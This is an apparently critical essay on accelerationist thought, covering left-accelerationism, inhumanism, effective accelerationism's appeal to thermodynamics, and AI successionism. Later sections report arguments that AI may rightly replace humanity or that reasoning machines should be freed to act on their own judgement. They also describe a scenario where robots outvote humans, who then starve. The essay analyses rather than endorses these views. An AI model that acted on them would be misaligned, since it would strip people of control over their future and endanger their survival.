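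Srnicek and Williams want humanity to survive, and they see the danger in continuing as before. Their manifesto opens with climate breakdown, which they say threatens the existence of the present human population. It ends with a choice between worldwide post-capitalism and a slow decline into permanent crisis and ecological collapse.

### Capitalism as the brake

Land holds that capital drives technology and politics slows it, while Srnicek and Williams hold the reverse. They note that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected capitalism to cut the working day to three hours, but work has since spread into evenings and weekends. Meanwhile, they argue, companies fight over patents and sell slightly better versions of the same gadgets.

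This complaint was easier to believe in 2013, when each year's phone looked much like the last, than it is now that private companies have built large language models. But the manifesto also makes a weaker claim, that capitalism directs technology towards needlessly narrow ends, which could be true however fast technology moves.

In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) offer a better mechanism, cheap labour. If a machine can pack boxes for $15 an hour and a person will do it for $12, a company has little reason to invest in the machine. Land expects competition to push profits into better machinery, but here it pushes the company to hire the cheaper worker. Srnicek and Williams report that fewer than a tenth of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed any. They also suspect that low wages help explain why productivity grew so slowly after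 the financial crisis.

The second step of the argument is that existing infrastructure can serve other purposes. The idea comes from biology. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and Srnicek and Williams bet that present technology likewise has features whose most important use is still to come. A retailer's software for predicting demand and moving stock, for instance, might distribute food or medicine in an economy without shareholders.

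Land told the *Guardian* in 2017 that separating self-propelling technology from capitalism is "a deep theoretical error". Governments paid for the early internet and for satellite navigation, which counts against his view as an account of where technology comes from. His view is more convincing as an account of how technology is designed. A warehouse system that times every worker's movements reflects its owner's purposes, and a cooperative that took it over would have to rewrite much of it. Srnicek and Williams accept that today's platforms favour capitalism but think people can reprogram them.

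### The four demands

*Inventing the Future* drops the word "accelerationism" and turns the manifesto's hopes into a programme. The Pensive Quill's *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016) quotes the book's four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and "the diminishment of the work ethic".

Srnicek and Williams treat full automation as an ideal that they don't expect anyone to reach completely. They cite estimates that machines could do between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, and use these figures as a target rather than a forecast. Under their proposal, governments would raise minimum wages, subsidize machinery, and pay for research into machines that replace workers instead of assisting them. In the box-packing example, a minimum wage of $16 would favour the machine. They thought engineers would need at least two decades to automate creative and emotional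 work. This was too cautious for some of this work, since chatbots now write stories and console lonely people. They leave open whether machines should ever look after children.

The shorter week, with a three-day weekend and no loss of pay, shares out the work that remains after automation. If automation removes a fifth of the 4,000 hours that a firm's 100 employees work each week, the firm can dismiss 20 people or cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 32. Srnicek and Williams argue that earlier waves of automation caused little lasting unemployment partly because working hours fell at the same time, from about 60 a week in 1900 to below 35 during the Great Depression. Shorter hours also make labour scarcer, which strengthens unions in negotiations. But an employer who keeps paying 100 full wages saves nothing on labour by automating, unless output rises. The two demands therefore depend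 on subsidies or on unions strong enough to insist on both.

The basic income must be enough to live on, go to everyone unconditionally, and supplement the welfare state rather than replace it. Its main purpose is political, because people who can afford to refuse a job can bargain over its terms. Employers would have to pay more for dull or dangerous work, which would give them a reason to automate it. Srnicek and Williams point out that Presidents Nixon and Carter both tried to legislate for something similar. They say most research finds a basic income relatively easy to finance, which seems optimistic. Paying £10,000 a year to each of Britain's roughly 54 million adults would cost £540 billion before any of it came back in tax, or around two-fifths of government spending.

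Weakening the work ethic would remove the cultural obstacle. Srnicek and Williams argue that the American plans failed largely because low-paid workers feared the stigma of welfare, which racial prejudice made worse. They trace the work ethic to a religious idea that people must suffer before they deserve a reward. They also think many people would be receptive to their argument, because a worldwide survey found that only 13 per cent of people feel engaged by their jobs.

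ZNetwork's *Workless utopias and the return of the future* praises how the demands reinforce one another in a deliberate positive feedback loop. Basic income raises the wages employers must offer for bad jobs, so employers automate those jobs, which leaves fewer hours of work to share.

In *Demanding a Post-Work World*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2015) argues that full automation would destroy the bargaining power that Srnicek and Williams's other demands are supposed to build. A strike by London's train drivers works because the trains need drivers, but if machines can do nearly everything, a strike inconveniences nobody. Srnicek and Williams could reply that a basic income makes strikes easier to sustain during the transition, but that helps only while employers still need workers. Afterwards, people would depend for their income on a state willing to tax the owners of the machines,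 and on those owners being unable to prevent it.

Ownership is therefore crucial, but none of the four demands changes who owns the machines. P2P Foundation (2016) makes this objection from further left, arguing that automation will mainly make workers more precarious and easier to exploit as long as capital monopolizes it.

### Maximal mastery

Land argues that nobody controls technology, and unconditional accelerationists add that nobody could. The manifesto instead calls for "maximal mastery over society and its environment".

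Srnicek and Williams reject the old picture of a clockwork universe that anyone with enough information could predict completely and control. Planners can still estimate a range of likely outcomes, act, observe what happens and adjust, much as a sailor can choose a course that avoids most storms without predicting each wave. This answers the weakest part of the unconditional accelerationists' argument, the assumption that steering requires an exact forecast. The answer is less convincing when the range of likely outcomes is very wide, as it probably is for the effects of a new technology thirty years from now.

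Williams (2013) argues in *Escape Velocities* that Land confuses speed with acceleration. In his view, capitalism speeds up within rules that never change, above all the rule that capital must accumulate, whereas real acceleration includes a choice of direction. While Land wants capital to be free from interference, Williams wants people to be free to do things, which requires knowledge, institutions and self-imposed rules.

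Williams also reports Negarestani's argument that computers are a poor basis for Land's runaway process because they work in separate steps and round off their measurements. In a complex system like the weather, such tiny differences grow into large ones. If this objection holds against Land, it also applies to the left, because the economic models meant to guide post-capitalist planning run on the same computers.

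The manifesto's main precedent is Cybersyn, which the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. A network of telex machines linked factories to a single mainframe computer, software checked the factories' performance, and officials could follow the results from an operations room. During a lorry owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the lorries still running. A military coup ended the project the following year. Srnicek and Williams reasonably blame political and technological constraints for its failure. The strike showed only that a government could coordinate deliveries in an emergency, and the project ended before anyone found out whether the system could run an economy.

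Srnicek and Williams criticize what they call folk politics, the left's preference for local, spontaneous and leaderless action. In April 2001, for example, protesters in Quebec City pulled down the fence around a summit of 34 heads of state and climbed onto it, but most went no further. The manifesto instead defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies, and accepts that secrecy and exclusion have a place in politics.

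This definition is risky because a ruling party can claim to pursue self-mastery on behalf of people it never consults. Srnicek and Williams ask for a legitimate central authority under collective control, combined with looser networks, and they say they fear a totalitarian centre. But they don't say how people would remove planners they no longer trusted, as voters can in elections. The media theorist Alexander Galloway, in *Brometheanism*, calls accelerationism paternalistic and elitist, and says it is exactly what internet entrepreneurs would like to hear from the left.

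### Reason without *Homo sapiens*

The manifesto ends with the hope that people will expand beyond the Earth and "our immediate bodily forms". Its philosophical support comes from Prometheanism. Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's essays, defended Prometheanism against the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a critic of human enhancement. Dupuy fears that people who regard everything as something they could have made will upset the balance between what we make and what we receive, such as birth and death. Brassier answers that the line between the two is arbitrary, and that treating it as fixed makes sense only if one thinks God drew it. People once considered smallpox a fact of life, for example. His argument removes one objection to remaking ourselves, but it doesn't establish which changes would be improvements.

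Rationalist inhumanism concerns what should survive the remaking of humanity. Its main defenders are Brassier, Negarestani and the British philosopher Peter Wolfendale. Wolfendale and James Trafford describe its aim as keeping rational agency, which they see as the core of humanism, and discarding whatever merely reflects the biology, psychology and history of our species.

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) begins by distinguishing sentience from sapience. A dog that backs away from creaking ice shows sentience, while a person who says that the ice is safe shows sapience, because she takes on obligations such as explaining how she knows and withdrawing the claim if the ice cracks. Negarestani thinks that to be human is to take part in this practice of giving and asking for reasons. He also thinks that being human is a commitment whose consequences people discover only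 by working them out. Similarly, the men who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal had committed themselves to more than they noticed, and later generations used their words against slavery.

This practice does not seem to require a human body. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, concludes that "human" is a transferable title, which an animal or a machine could earn by taking responsibility for its judgments. Whoever grants the title must let the holder act as it thinks it should. He writes that we must "liberate that which liberates itself from you", and that anything else would perpetuate slavery.

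Inhumanism doesn't call for human extinction, because counting machines as persons doesn't make humans any less so. It also gives people a protection that Land's theory does not, since nothing in that theory requires capital to be justified to us. Under inhumanism, a reasoning machine that killed us would break the rules of the practice that made it a person, although those rules couldn't stop a machine that chose to break them.

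The protection has gaps even if everyone obeys the rules. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can't give reasons, so a theory that bases human significance on reasoning has trouble explaining why they matter as much as anyone else. The theory gives the species as a whole no special claim either. Negarestani writes that reason's main objective is "to maintain and enhance itself", and in the second part of the essay, also in e-flux, he asks whether it will be "worthwhile or useful" to call what remains after enough revision human at all. Glass Bead's *Inhumanism reason blackness feminism* similarly concludes that what human reason aims for may displace the human. If people freely chose to have no more children and left the world to reasoning machines, an inhumanist would have little ground for objecting. This view is close to successionism, although Negarestani argues for freeing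 such machines rather than making way for them.

### Is inhumanism antihumanism?

In *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim argue that inhumanism is antihumanism under a new name, because both deny that human beings have a stable nature. They also accuse inhumanists of voluntarism, meaning that they imagine a will free to act without natural or mental limits. In their view, nobody can say what is good for people without an idea of human nature, and the welfare of individuals gives way to endless upgrading. They conclude that inhumanism repeats Land's pattern and leaves room for subjugation, because humans must eventually disappear.

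Noys endorses the book and calls its effect devastating. He borrows a phrase from the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács to describe left-accelerationism as a combination of left-wing ethics and right-wing epistemology. He uses "right-wing epistemology" to mean mainly Nietzsche's hostility to reason. He grants that some of the movement's thinkers have since turned to reason and to Hegel, but he still finds the old emphasis on will and choice in their later thinking.

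Negarestani had answered much of this before the book appeared. He argues that traditional humanists and antihumanists both make the mistake of first deciding what human beings *are* and then deducing how they should live. Traditional humanists find a divine spark and conclude that man is sacred, while antihumanists find only an animal and conclude that he is nothing special. Inhumanists instead define the human by the ability to judge and revise such conclusions. On voluntarism, Negarestani (2014) says in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* that a commitment cannot be a "voluntaristic impulse" free of consequences and growing obligations.

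This is a good reply to the charge of voluntarism, because someone who has to justify every step isn't acting on will alone. It is less convincing about welfare. Pain is bad for a person because she is sentient, whether or not she can give reasons, and Negarestani's account of the human sets sentience aside. Fluss and Frim overstate when they say that inhumanism must abolish people, but they are right that it offers no firm reason to keep them.

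### Redesigning bodies

A feminist line of accelerationist thought treats the question of human nature more practically. Sadie Plant, the CCRU's founder, argued in *Zeros + Ones* (1997) that women and machines have a shared history. Women worked the looms, telephone switchboards and typewriters, and men treated both as tools. Plant expected that as machines slipped out of men's control, women would too. Like Land, she trusted the technological process to bring about change, so her feminism hardly needed a political programme.

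The *Xenofeminist Manifesto* (2015), by a collective of six women called Laboria Cuboniks, calls for abolishing gender as a basis for power and ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" The collective criticizes feminists who treat gender as a product of culture but sex as a fact of biology, arguing that this places sex beyond the reach of politics. It also refuses to concede reason to men, which puts it on Negarestani's side of the argument rather than Land's. Its practical examples include abortion clinics that treat patients remotely and online forums where people share advice on hormone therapy, which it hopes to combine into a system of free, open-source medicine.

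Fluss and Frim see this as another denial of nature. But hormone therapy depends on detailed knowledge of what hormones do, so changing nature in this way requires studying it closely. The xenofeminists also want to alter bodies for the benefit of the individuals who live in them, and none of the examples requires anyone to disappear. Helen Hester, a member of the collective, later wrote *After Work* (2023) with Srnicek. The book extends the argument for free time to housework and care.

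### Who owns AI

Srnicek has since turned from what people might do with technology to who controls it. In *Silicon Empires*, Srnicek (2025) denies that current AI is a disruptive technology and looks for the economic forces behind its expansion. According to Cerkez's (2026) review of the book, *AI interregnum*, Srnicek divides the industry into four layers. Nvidia dominates chips, with up to 92 per cent of the graphics processor market. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold about 64 per cent of the cloud computing market. Competition is much stronger among companies that build models and stronger still among those that sell applications, but both depend on the layers beneath them.

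This gives large companies influence over firms they don't own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. Big companies also hire away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, which avoids the attention of regulators. Srnicek calls this "control without ownership". In his account, the companies follow different strategies, with Amazon selling infrastructure, OpenAI pursuing the most advanced models, and Meta giving models away.

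The book then moves from companies to states. Silicon Valley used to favour free trade and small government, and according to Public Seminar (2026), Srnicek wants to explain its growing fusion with state and military interests. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have revised their policies since early 2024 to allow work with the American military. Srnicek contrasts an American strategy of building the best models with a Chinese one of spreading AI through many industries. He suspects the Chinese strategy may win in the long run, though American controls on advanced chips hinder it.

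The manifesto's plan to repurpose existing technology now looks harder to carry out. In 2013 Srnicek and Williams wrote that people "can and will" reprogram the platforms of production and finance, and a dozen years later about ten companies control the platforms that matter most for AI. An older socialist argument is that concentration could make a takeover easier. In 1910 the economist Rudolf Hilferding observed that a government that took over six large Berlin banks would control most of German industry. But a government that nationalized its data centres would still need the next generation of chips from Nvidia, and it might need the US government's permission to buy them.

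## Effective accelerationism and the argument from physics

Srnicek and Williams want people to plan the development of technology together, whereas effective accelerationists would leave it to markets. The movement's founders argue that the laws of physics support this choice. They make the argument mainly in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which two writers published in July 2022 under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs energy-efficient hardware for AI.

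Jezos and bayeslord mention Land only in a footnote, as an earlier writer who regarded capitalism as a form of intelligence. They reach the same idea by starting from molecules, and they openly say that people should help the process along, which Land never quite argues.

### From molecules to markets

The argument begins with free energy, energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. Living things take in free energy, use it to maintain and copy themselves, and give off heat. The heat raises the entropy of their surroundings. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many arrangements of the atoms would look the same to us.

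Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They think this explains why life copies itself, since two bacteria use up sugar faster than one, and they treat evolution as a special case of the same tendency. They see intelligence as a faster version of evolution. For example, a farmer can dig a well in a week, while a species may need thousands of generations to adapt to drought.

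They then extend the idea to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". These compete for resources, which in a capitalist economy usually go to whichever is most useful to civilization as a whole. On this account capitalism is an intelligence too, because it finds energy and uses it to make civilization grow.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should speed this process up and that governments should not try to steer it. They argue that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the few people at the top controls everything beneath them. They also want as much experimentation as possible, citing a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They call all this following the "will of the universe".

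The experimenters need not be human. One tenet states that "e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos goes further and describes himself as a post-humanist, who thinks that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. The notes compare insisting on the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They don't call for anyone's death, but human extinction would not count as a loss in their terms if something equally intelligent and conscious carried on. (Whether AI *should* take our place is the separate question of successionism.)

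### What the Crooks relation compares

The physics comes mainly from Jeremy England, who developed the idea of dissipative adaptation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) defines it, when an outside source of energy keeps driving a fluctuating system, the states most likely to appear and last tend to be those with a history of absorbing an exceptional amount of work and then releasing it as heat. A child on a swing absorbs more energy from pushes that match the swing's rhythm, and some arrangements of molecules likewise absorb more energy from a given source than others. The extra energy can carry the molecules over a barrier into a new arrangement, and once they have released it as heat, they can't easily go back.

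England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999 in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. Imagine filming a small system as it changes and then running the film backwards. If the change releases enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by S, then

probability of the change ÷ probability of its reversal = exp(S/k),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit of entropy for single molecules. If S is 10k, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is a tiny amount of entropy, around half of what a cell produces when it breaks down one molecule of its standard fuel. Everyday events produce vastly more, so nobody ever sees a billiard ball at rest draw heat from the table and roll away.

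The figure of 22,000 compares the probability of a change with that of its reversal, not with the probabilities of other possible changes. Suppose a molecule in state A can turn into B or C in the next second. Turning into B produces 10k of entropy and has a one in a million chance of happening. Turning into C produces only 1k and has a one in two chance. Both changes satisfy the relation, provided that B turns back into A with a probability of one in 22 billion and C does so with a probability of 18 per cent. Turning into B is therefore half a million times less likely than turning into C, even though it produces ten times as much entropy.

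Jezos and bayeslord seem to have made this mistake when they wrote that the universe exponentially favours futures with more entropy. The exponential in the Crooks relation gives how much more likely a path is than the same path in reverse.

In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) tried to compare different outcomes by dividing one such relation by another. They found that four things affect which outcome is more likely: how many microscopic arrangements it includes, how easily it reverts to the starting point, how much heat its formation gives off on average, and how reliably it gives off that heat. Easy reversal matters because it usually means there are few high barriers in either direction. More heat makes an outcome more likely only if the other three are equal. In the example above, C's easier reversal is worth about 22 on a logarithmic scale and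 B's extra entropy is worth 9, so C leads by 13, or odds of roughly half a million to one.

The effect is real when the other factors are equal. In their simplest model, a particle sits in the middle one of three equally deep hollows, with equal barriers on both sides. An outside force makes the left-hand hollow and its barrier rise and fall together. The particle tends to jump left when that barrier is low. The hollow is low then too, so the particle gives off heat as it lands. If the barriers are ten times the typical energy of random thermal motion, their formula implies that the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as right, even though it could return equally easily from either side.

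Perunov and colleagues acknowledged that their general expression is hard to use, because it requires the probability of every reversal, and anyone who knew all of those could simulate the system instead. They simplified it by considering only the more likely paths, and argued that driven matter should tend towards arrangements that dissipate energy reliably. They suggested that sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes may form this way. A hurricane dissipates enormous amounts of energy without anything resembling thought, so dissipative adaptation, even where it works, need not lead to intelligence.

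It need not lead to greater energy capture either. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, describes a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which absorbed work helped a chemical mixture change irreversibly, but the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones. Similarly, a satellite needs a huge amount of fuel to reach orbit but almost none to stay there. Marsh is broadly sympathetic to England, but calls the link between England's equation and actual physical systems "still somewhat controversial".

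An earlier paper fits the e/acc argument even less well. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) calculated the minimum heat a bacterium must give off when it divides, given how fast it grows and how slowly its parts decay. *E. coli* gives off less than three times this minimum, which England finds impressively little. The same calculation helps explain why RNA may have copied itself before DNA did. DNA lasts far longer than RNA, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the roughly 10 that the reaction provides. RNA needs to release only 7, so the molecule that can replicate at that speed is the one that has to release less heat.

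### From dissipation to intelligence

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much about life. Sunlight turns into heat whether it hits a tree or bare soil. The tree gets some useful work out of the light first, but the total entropy produced is about the same. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total solar energy, yet it has no life.

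A defender could point out that life can raise the total somewhat, since forests absorb more sunlight than pale sand. But a car park also absorbs more sunlight than sand. We would still have to study a particular planet's chemistry in detail to learn whether it will produce life, and according to the essay, England's equation helps little with that.

The same essay also raises an objection based on black holes, which contain far more entropy than all the stars and living things in the observable universe. Anyone who bases their values on the universe's tendency to produce entropy should therefore prefer a collapsing star to a civilization. By England's figures, growing a kilogram of bacteria (dry weight) produces about 10²⁷ k of entropy, while dropping that kilogram into a black hole with the mass of the Sun would produce about 10⁴⁷ k, a hundred billion billion times as much.

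This objection refutes entropy as a goal, but it is weaker against the prediction. England's theory concerns the outcomes that a driven system can reach, and a black hole is not one that the Earth can reach. Life might therefore be a likely outcome here even if black holes dominate the universe as a whole. However, the theory also requires an outside source that does work on the system, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. Given enough detail, we can therefore apply the theory to a planet under a star, but not to the universe whose "will" Jezos and bayeslord describe.

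Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) is friendlier. It agrees that we should align ourselves with the will of the universe, but argues that we will need new physics, perhaps very different from today's, to understand how life and consciousness arise. This is reasonable, but it implies that present physics doesn't establish the argument. It also casts doubt on the notes' claim that an unconscious "zombie" superintelligence would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, since none of England's equations contains a term for consciousness.

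The appeal to Fisher's theorem has a different problem. Variety helps a population because failures usually stay small. A lethal mutation kills one antelope, and the herd continues. If one mutation could kill the whole herd, more variety might make things worse. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing human extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving ten years would be only about 37 per cent, however fast the laboratories were improving.

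Verdon faced this objection in a 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. The host, the physicist Steve Hsu, suggested that people worried about AI would accept a lot of variety if they could limit the worst outcomes. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because unpredictable inventions come from the same extremes as the worst outcomes. He is probably right that broad controls would prevent some good surprises. But a rule against releasing engineered viruses would leave most good surprises untouched, so the trade is possible in at least some cases.

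### Measuring progress in watts

Verdon wants to judge civilizations by the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization uses about as much power as a planet makes available, Type II uses the whole output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10,

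where P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts and Type II to 10²⁶. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. Every tenfold increase in power adds only 0.1. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, we would reach Type I in a little over 300 years.

The scale is useful to astronomers looking for distant civilizations because they might detect a civilization's waste heat without knowing how it used the energy. But because the scale ignores how energy is used, it is a poor measure of how well a civilization is doing. If a household replaces a 60-watt bulb with an 8-watt LED, it gets the same light, but humanity's K falls very slightly. Verdon's company is trying to do more computing with less energy, which on its face would also lower K.

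His best reply is that people would use the savings to compute more, so total energy use would rise. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expect much the same thing but consider it a danger. They say that if AI made factories more efficient, companies would probably produce more instead of keeping the savings, and the environmental damage could grow. Because the two sides largely agree about what would happen, we can't use the scale to decide between them.

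Verdon also describes the measure more narrowly than Sagan did, as free energy used to sustain and grow civilization. This excludes the black hole, which doesn't sustain a civilization. But we have to decide which uses of energy matter, because that distinction isn't in the equations of physics. A joule that runs a hospital ventilator is the same quantity of energy as a joule that warms an empty room.

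### From prediction to duty

Even if a prediction were certain to be right, it wouldn't follow that we should help it come true. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A reader's comment beneath the 2022 notes illustrates the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. He says the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem, and he spends the rest of the appointment explaining nitrogen. He may be right about nitrogen, but that gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

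Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" can be read as advice to people who already want to survive. He told Manifold that genes, ideas and organizations all compete to persist, and that those that stand still get left behind. Read this way, the slogan avoids Hume's objection because it doesn't claim to derive a duty from physics alone. Similarly, a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without first proving that people have a duty to be healthy.

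Whether the advice is sound depends on what someone wants to preserve. Verdon says that people who remain biologically human and unchanged will gradually die out, while people who change quickly will stop resembling what they were. Someone who wants a future for intelligence of any kind can accept that, but someone who wants a future for human beings needs evidence that acceleration improves humans' chances. The general fact that living things compete doesn't provide it. Persistence doesn't even require energy or intelligence. Some zircon crystals in Western Australia have lasted 4.4 billion years because they are very hard.

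Verdon's second argument is against utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He considers pleasure and pain noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. He argues that if we pursue the signal for its own sake, we will end up with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos, so we should pursue persistence directly and measure it in physical terms. He adds that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics.

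Many philosophers share his worry about maximizing pleasure, but his alternative has worse problems. Morphine doesn't help a dying patient persist or pass on genes, yet almost everyone thinks the doctor should give it. Pain may have evolved as a warning, but people still suffer from it when the warning is useless. If suffering doesn't count because physics has no quantity for it, progress shouldn't count either, since someone has to choose which physical quantity measures it.

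A supporter might instead say that they simply like the idea of a universe full of thinking beings. That wish is understandable, and I suspect most readers of science fiction have felt it to some degree. But people also want other things, including their children's survival, and thermodynamics gives no reason to rank this wish above the others.

### Andreessen's human version

The investor Marc Andreessen supports much the same programme for more familiar reasons. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he promises that growth will make everything cheap and plentiful, and suggests that the Earth could easily support 50 billion people. He borrows Land's picture of technology and markets as one "techno-capital machine", but where Land describes humanity as the machine's temporary host, Andreessen says the machine works for us and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He offers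 little argument against Land's view beyond his general confidence that markets serve people's needs.

O'Neill and colleagues find that confidence more worrying than the faith in technology. They object that effective accelerationists want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system and neglect the need for social innovation. This is a little unfair, since capitalist countries now have central banks, safety regulators and public pensions, but the manifesto does treat many attempts to restrain markets as obstacles.

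Andreessen also wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use about four times the world average, so humanity would use about 4,000 times as much energy as today and reach about 1.09 on the Kardashev scale. If people released all that energy as extra heat on the Earth's surface, it would amount to around two-thirds of the sunlight the planet absorbs, and the Earth would become too hot for us to survive. So even a promise of abundance for humans on Earth would require moving most of the activity into space, where Verdon also expects much of our computing to go.

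The manifesto's tone draws heavily on Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism in 1909. Marinetti celebrated speed, racing cars and war, and later supported Mussolini. In his founding manifesto, he wrote that poetry must be a violent attack on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen repeats the passage with "technology" in place of "poetry" and credits it only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". His closing list of patron saints of techno-optimism includes Marinetti, Land, Jezos and bayeslord.

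Borrowing these lines doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, since he leaves out Marinetti's praise of war and argues that technologically strong liberal democracies protect peace. But the lines present struggle and conquest as beautiful whether or not anyone becomes richer, which his economic argument can't do. Turing Church welcomes the connection and illustrates its article with an old train, a favourite Futurist symbol of accelerating progress.

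The borrowing also only partly suits a human-centred view. Marinetti wanted the unknown to bow before *man*, as Andreessen does, but he soon wrote about a "multiplied man" who would fuse with his machines and lose the capacity for moral suffering. Futurism already included both the idea that humans would master technology and the idea that technology would replace them.

### How Verdon's account has changed

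E/acc includes both Andreessen and the Jezos of 2022, who differ about whether the future must contain humans. The founding notes attribute post-humanism only to "parts of" the movement. According to Turing Church, Verdon said after his identity was revealed that e/acc is a framework others can "fork", as programmers copy a project and take it in a new direction. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc was an early fork. Many people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles probably just wanted faster progress and less regulation, and did not want humanity replaced.

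Verdon has presented his view in different ways. In December 2023, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* introduced e/acc as a movement that considers rapid technological progress the ethically best course for humanity, with AI as a great social equalizer. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) opened with one of his posts as Jezos. In it, he mocks unnamed rivals for trying to make an artificial god that resembles people and says his own side serves "the thermodynamic god that created us".

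By 2026 Verdon was talking more about persistence than about entropy. He told Manifold that he wants to maximize civilization's "coherence time", meaning roughly how long it can hold itself together. He now draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston and says that he and some of Friston's associates are preparing work on the theory. That work will have to address the fact that Friston and Verdon mean different things by "free energy". Friston's is a statistical quantity that is high when an organism predicts its surroundings badly, so organisms try to keep it low. Verdon means thermodynamic free energy, and he wants civilization to capture as much of it as possible. Better prediction may well help an organism find food, but that link has to be argued for separately, and an organism that predicts well might also get by on less food.

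His attitude to human biology has softened too. In 2022 he expected consciousness to leave biological materials behind. He now calls the biological substrate "totally underexplored", points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and hopes that AI will help people live longer and become more intelligent. If settlers on Mars needed different bodies, he would rather engineer the changes than let natural selection kill most of the settlers. He hopes for a symbiosis in which neither humans nor machines are parasites on the other. He wants to align machines with human wishes, and also to align human culture with the persistence of machines.

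Verdon still holds the tenet about biology, and wants a morality that is neutral between substrates. He expects some people to alter their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to have no connection with humans at all, and he says he is at peace with all of these paths. When Hsu brought up people who would veto any future without humans, Verdon answered that every bit of information is fighting for its existence and that they must accelerate or die. He seems to hope that humans will be part of the future, but he doesn't make their survival a requirement for a good future.

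## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

Verdon would accept a future without humans, as long as something conscious carried on. Successionists go further and hold that AI *should* take humanity's place, or may rightly do so. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the view, but the idea is decades older. Its defenders rely on ethics more than on physics or economics, so they could be right even if Land and Verdon are wrong about where technology is heading.

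### What "extinction" covers

AI might kill everyone. People might choose to have fewer and fewer children until nobody was left. They might change their bodies and minds until their descendants no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*. Or they might survive but lose all influence over what happens, which people often call extinction even though it is not.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only extinction by killing. It leaves out falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become about eight million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, during which people could change their minds at any point.

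But if humans lose power, they may not survive. Critch and Tsimerman describe a future in which robots win legal rights, take over nearly all jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels for the machines then pays better than growing food. Humans can't afford the food that remains and don't have the votes to change the law, so most of them starve, although nobody set out to kill them. Anyone who accepts humans losing power as long as they survive therefore has to explain how they would get food.

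Opponents of successionism also separate two claims that its supporters often make together. Control successionists think human judgement should not steer the future. In a mild form, this might mean only that AI officials who can't take bribes would run some institutions better than people do. In a strong form, AIs would direct the world, and even individual lives, by their own will. Experiential successionists think a universe in which only AIs had experiences could be good, perhaps better than ours.

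Neither claim implies the other. Someone might want wise machines to govern ten billion contented humans, while someone else might think a universe of happy machines would be wonderful but still insist that humans decide whether to create it.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two possible sources of humanity's replacements. Some people want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers. Others want to build new AIs from scratch, which Torres compares to an invasive species let loose on an island. Philosophers have long disputed whether a copied mind would be the original person or only a good imitation, so even people who chose to become software couldn't be sure they would survive the change.

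### From mind children to a worthy successor

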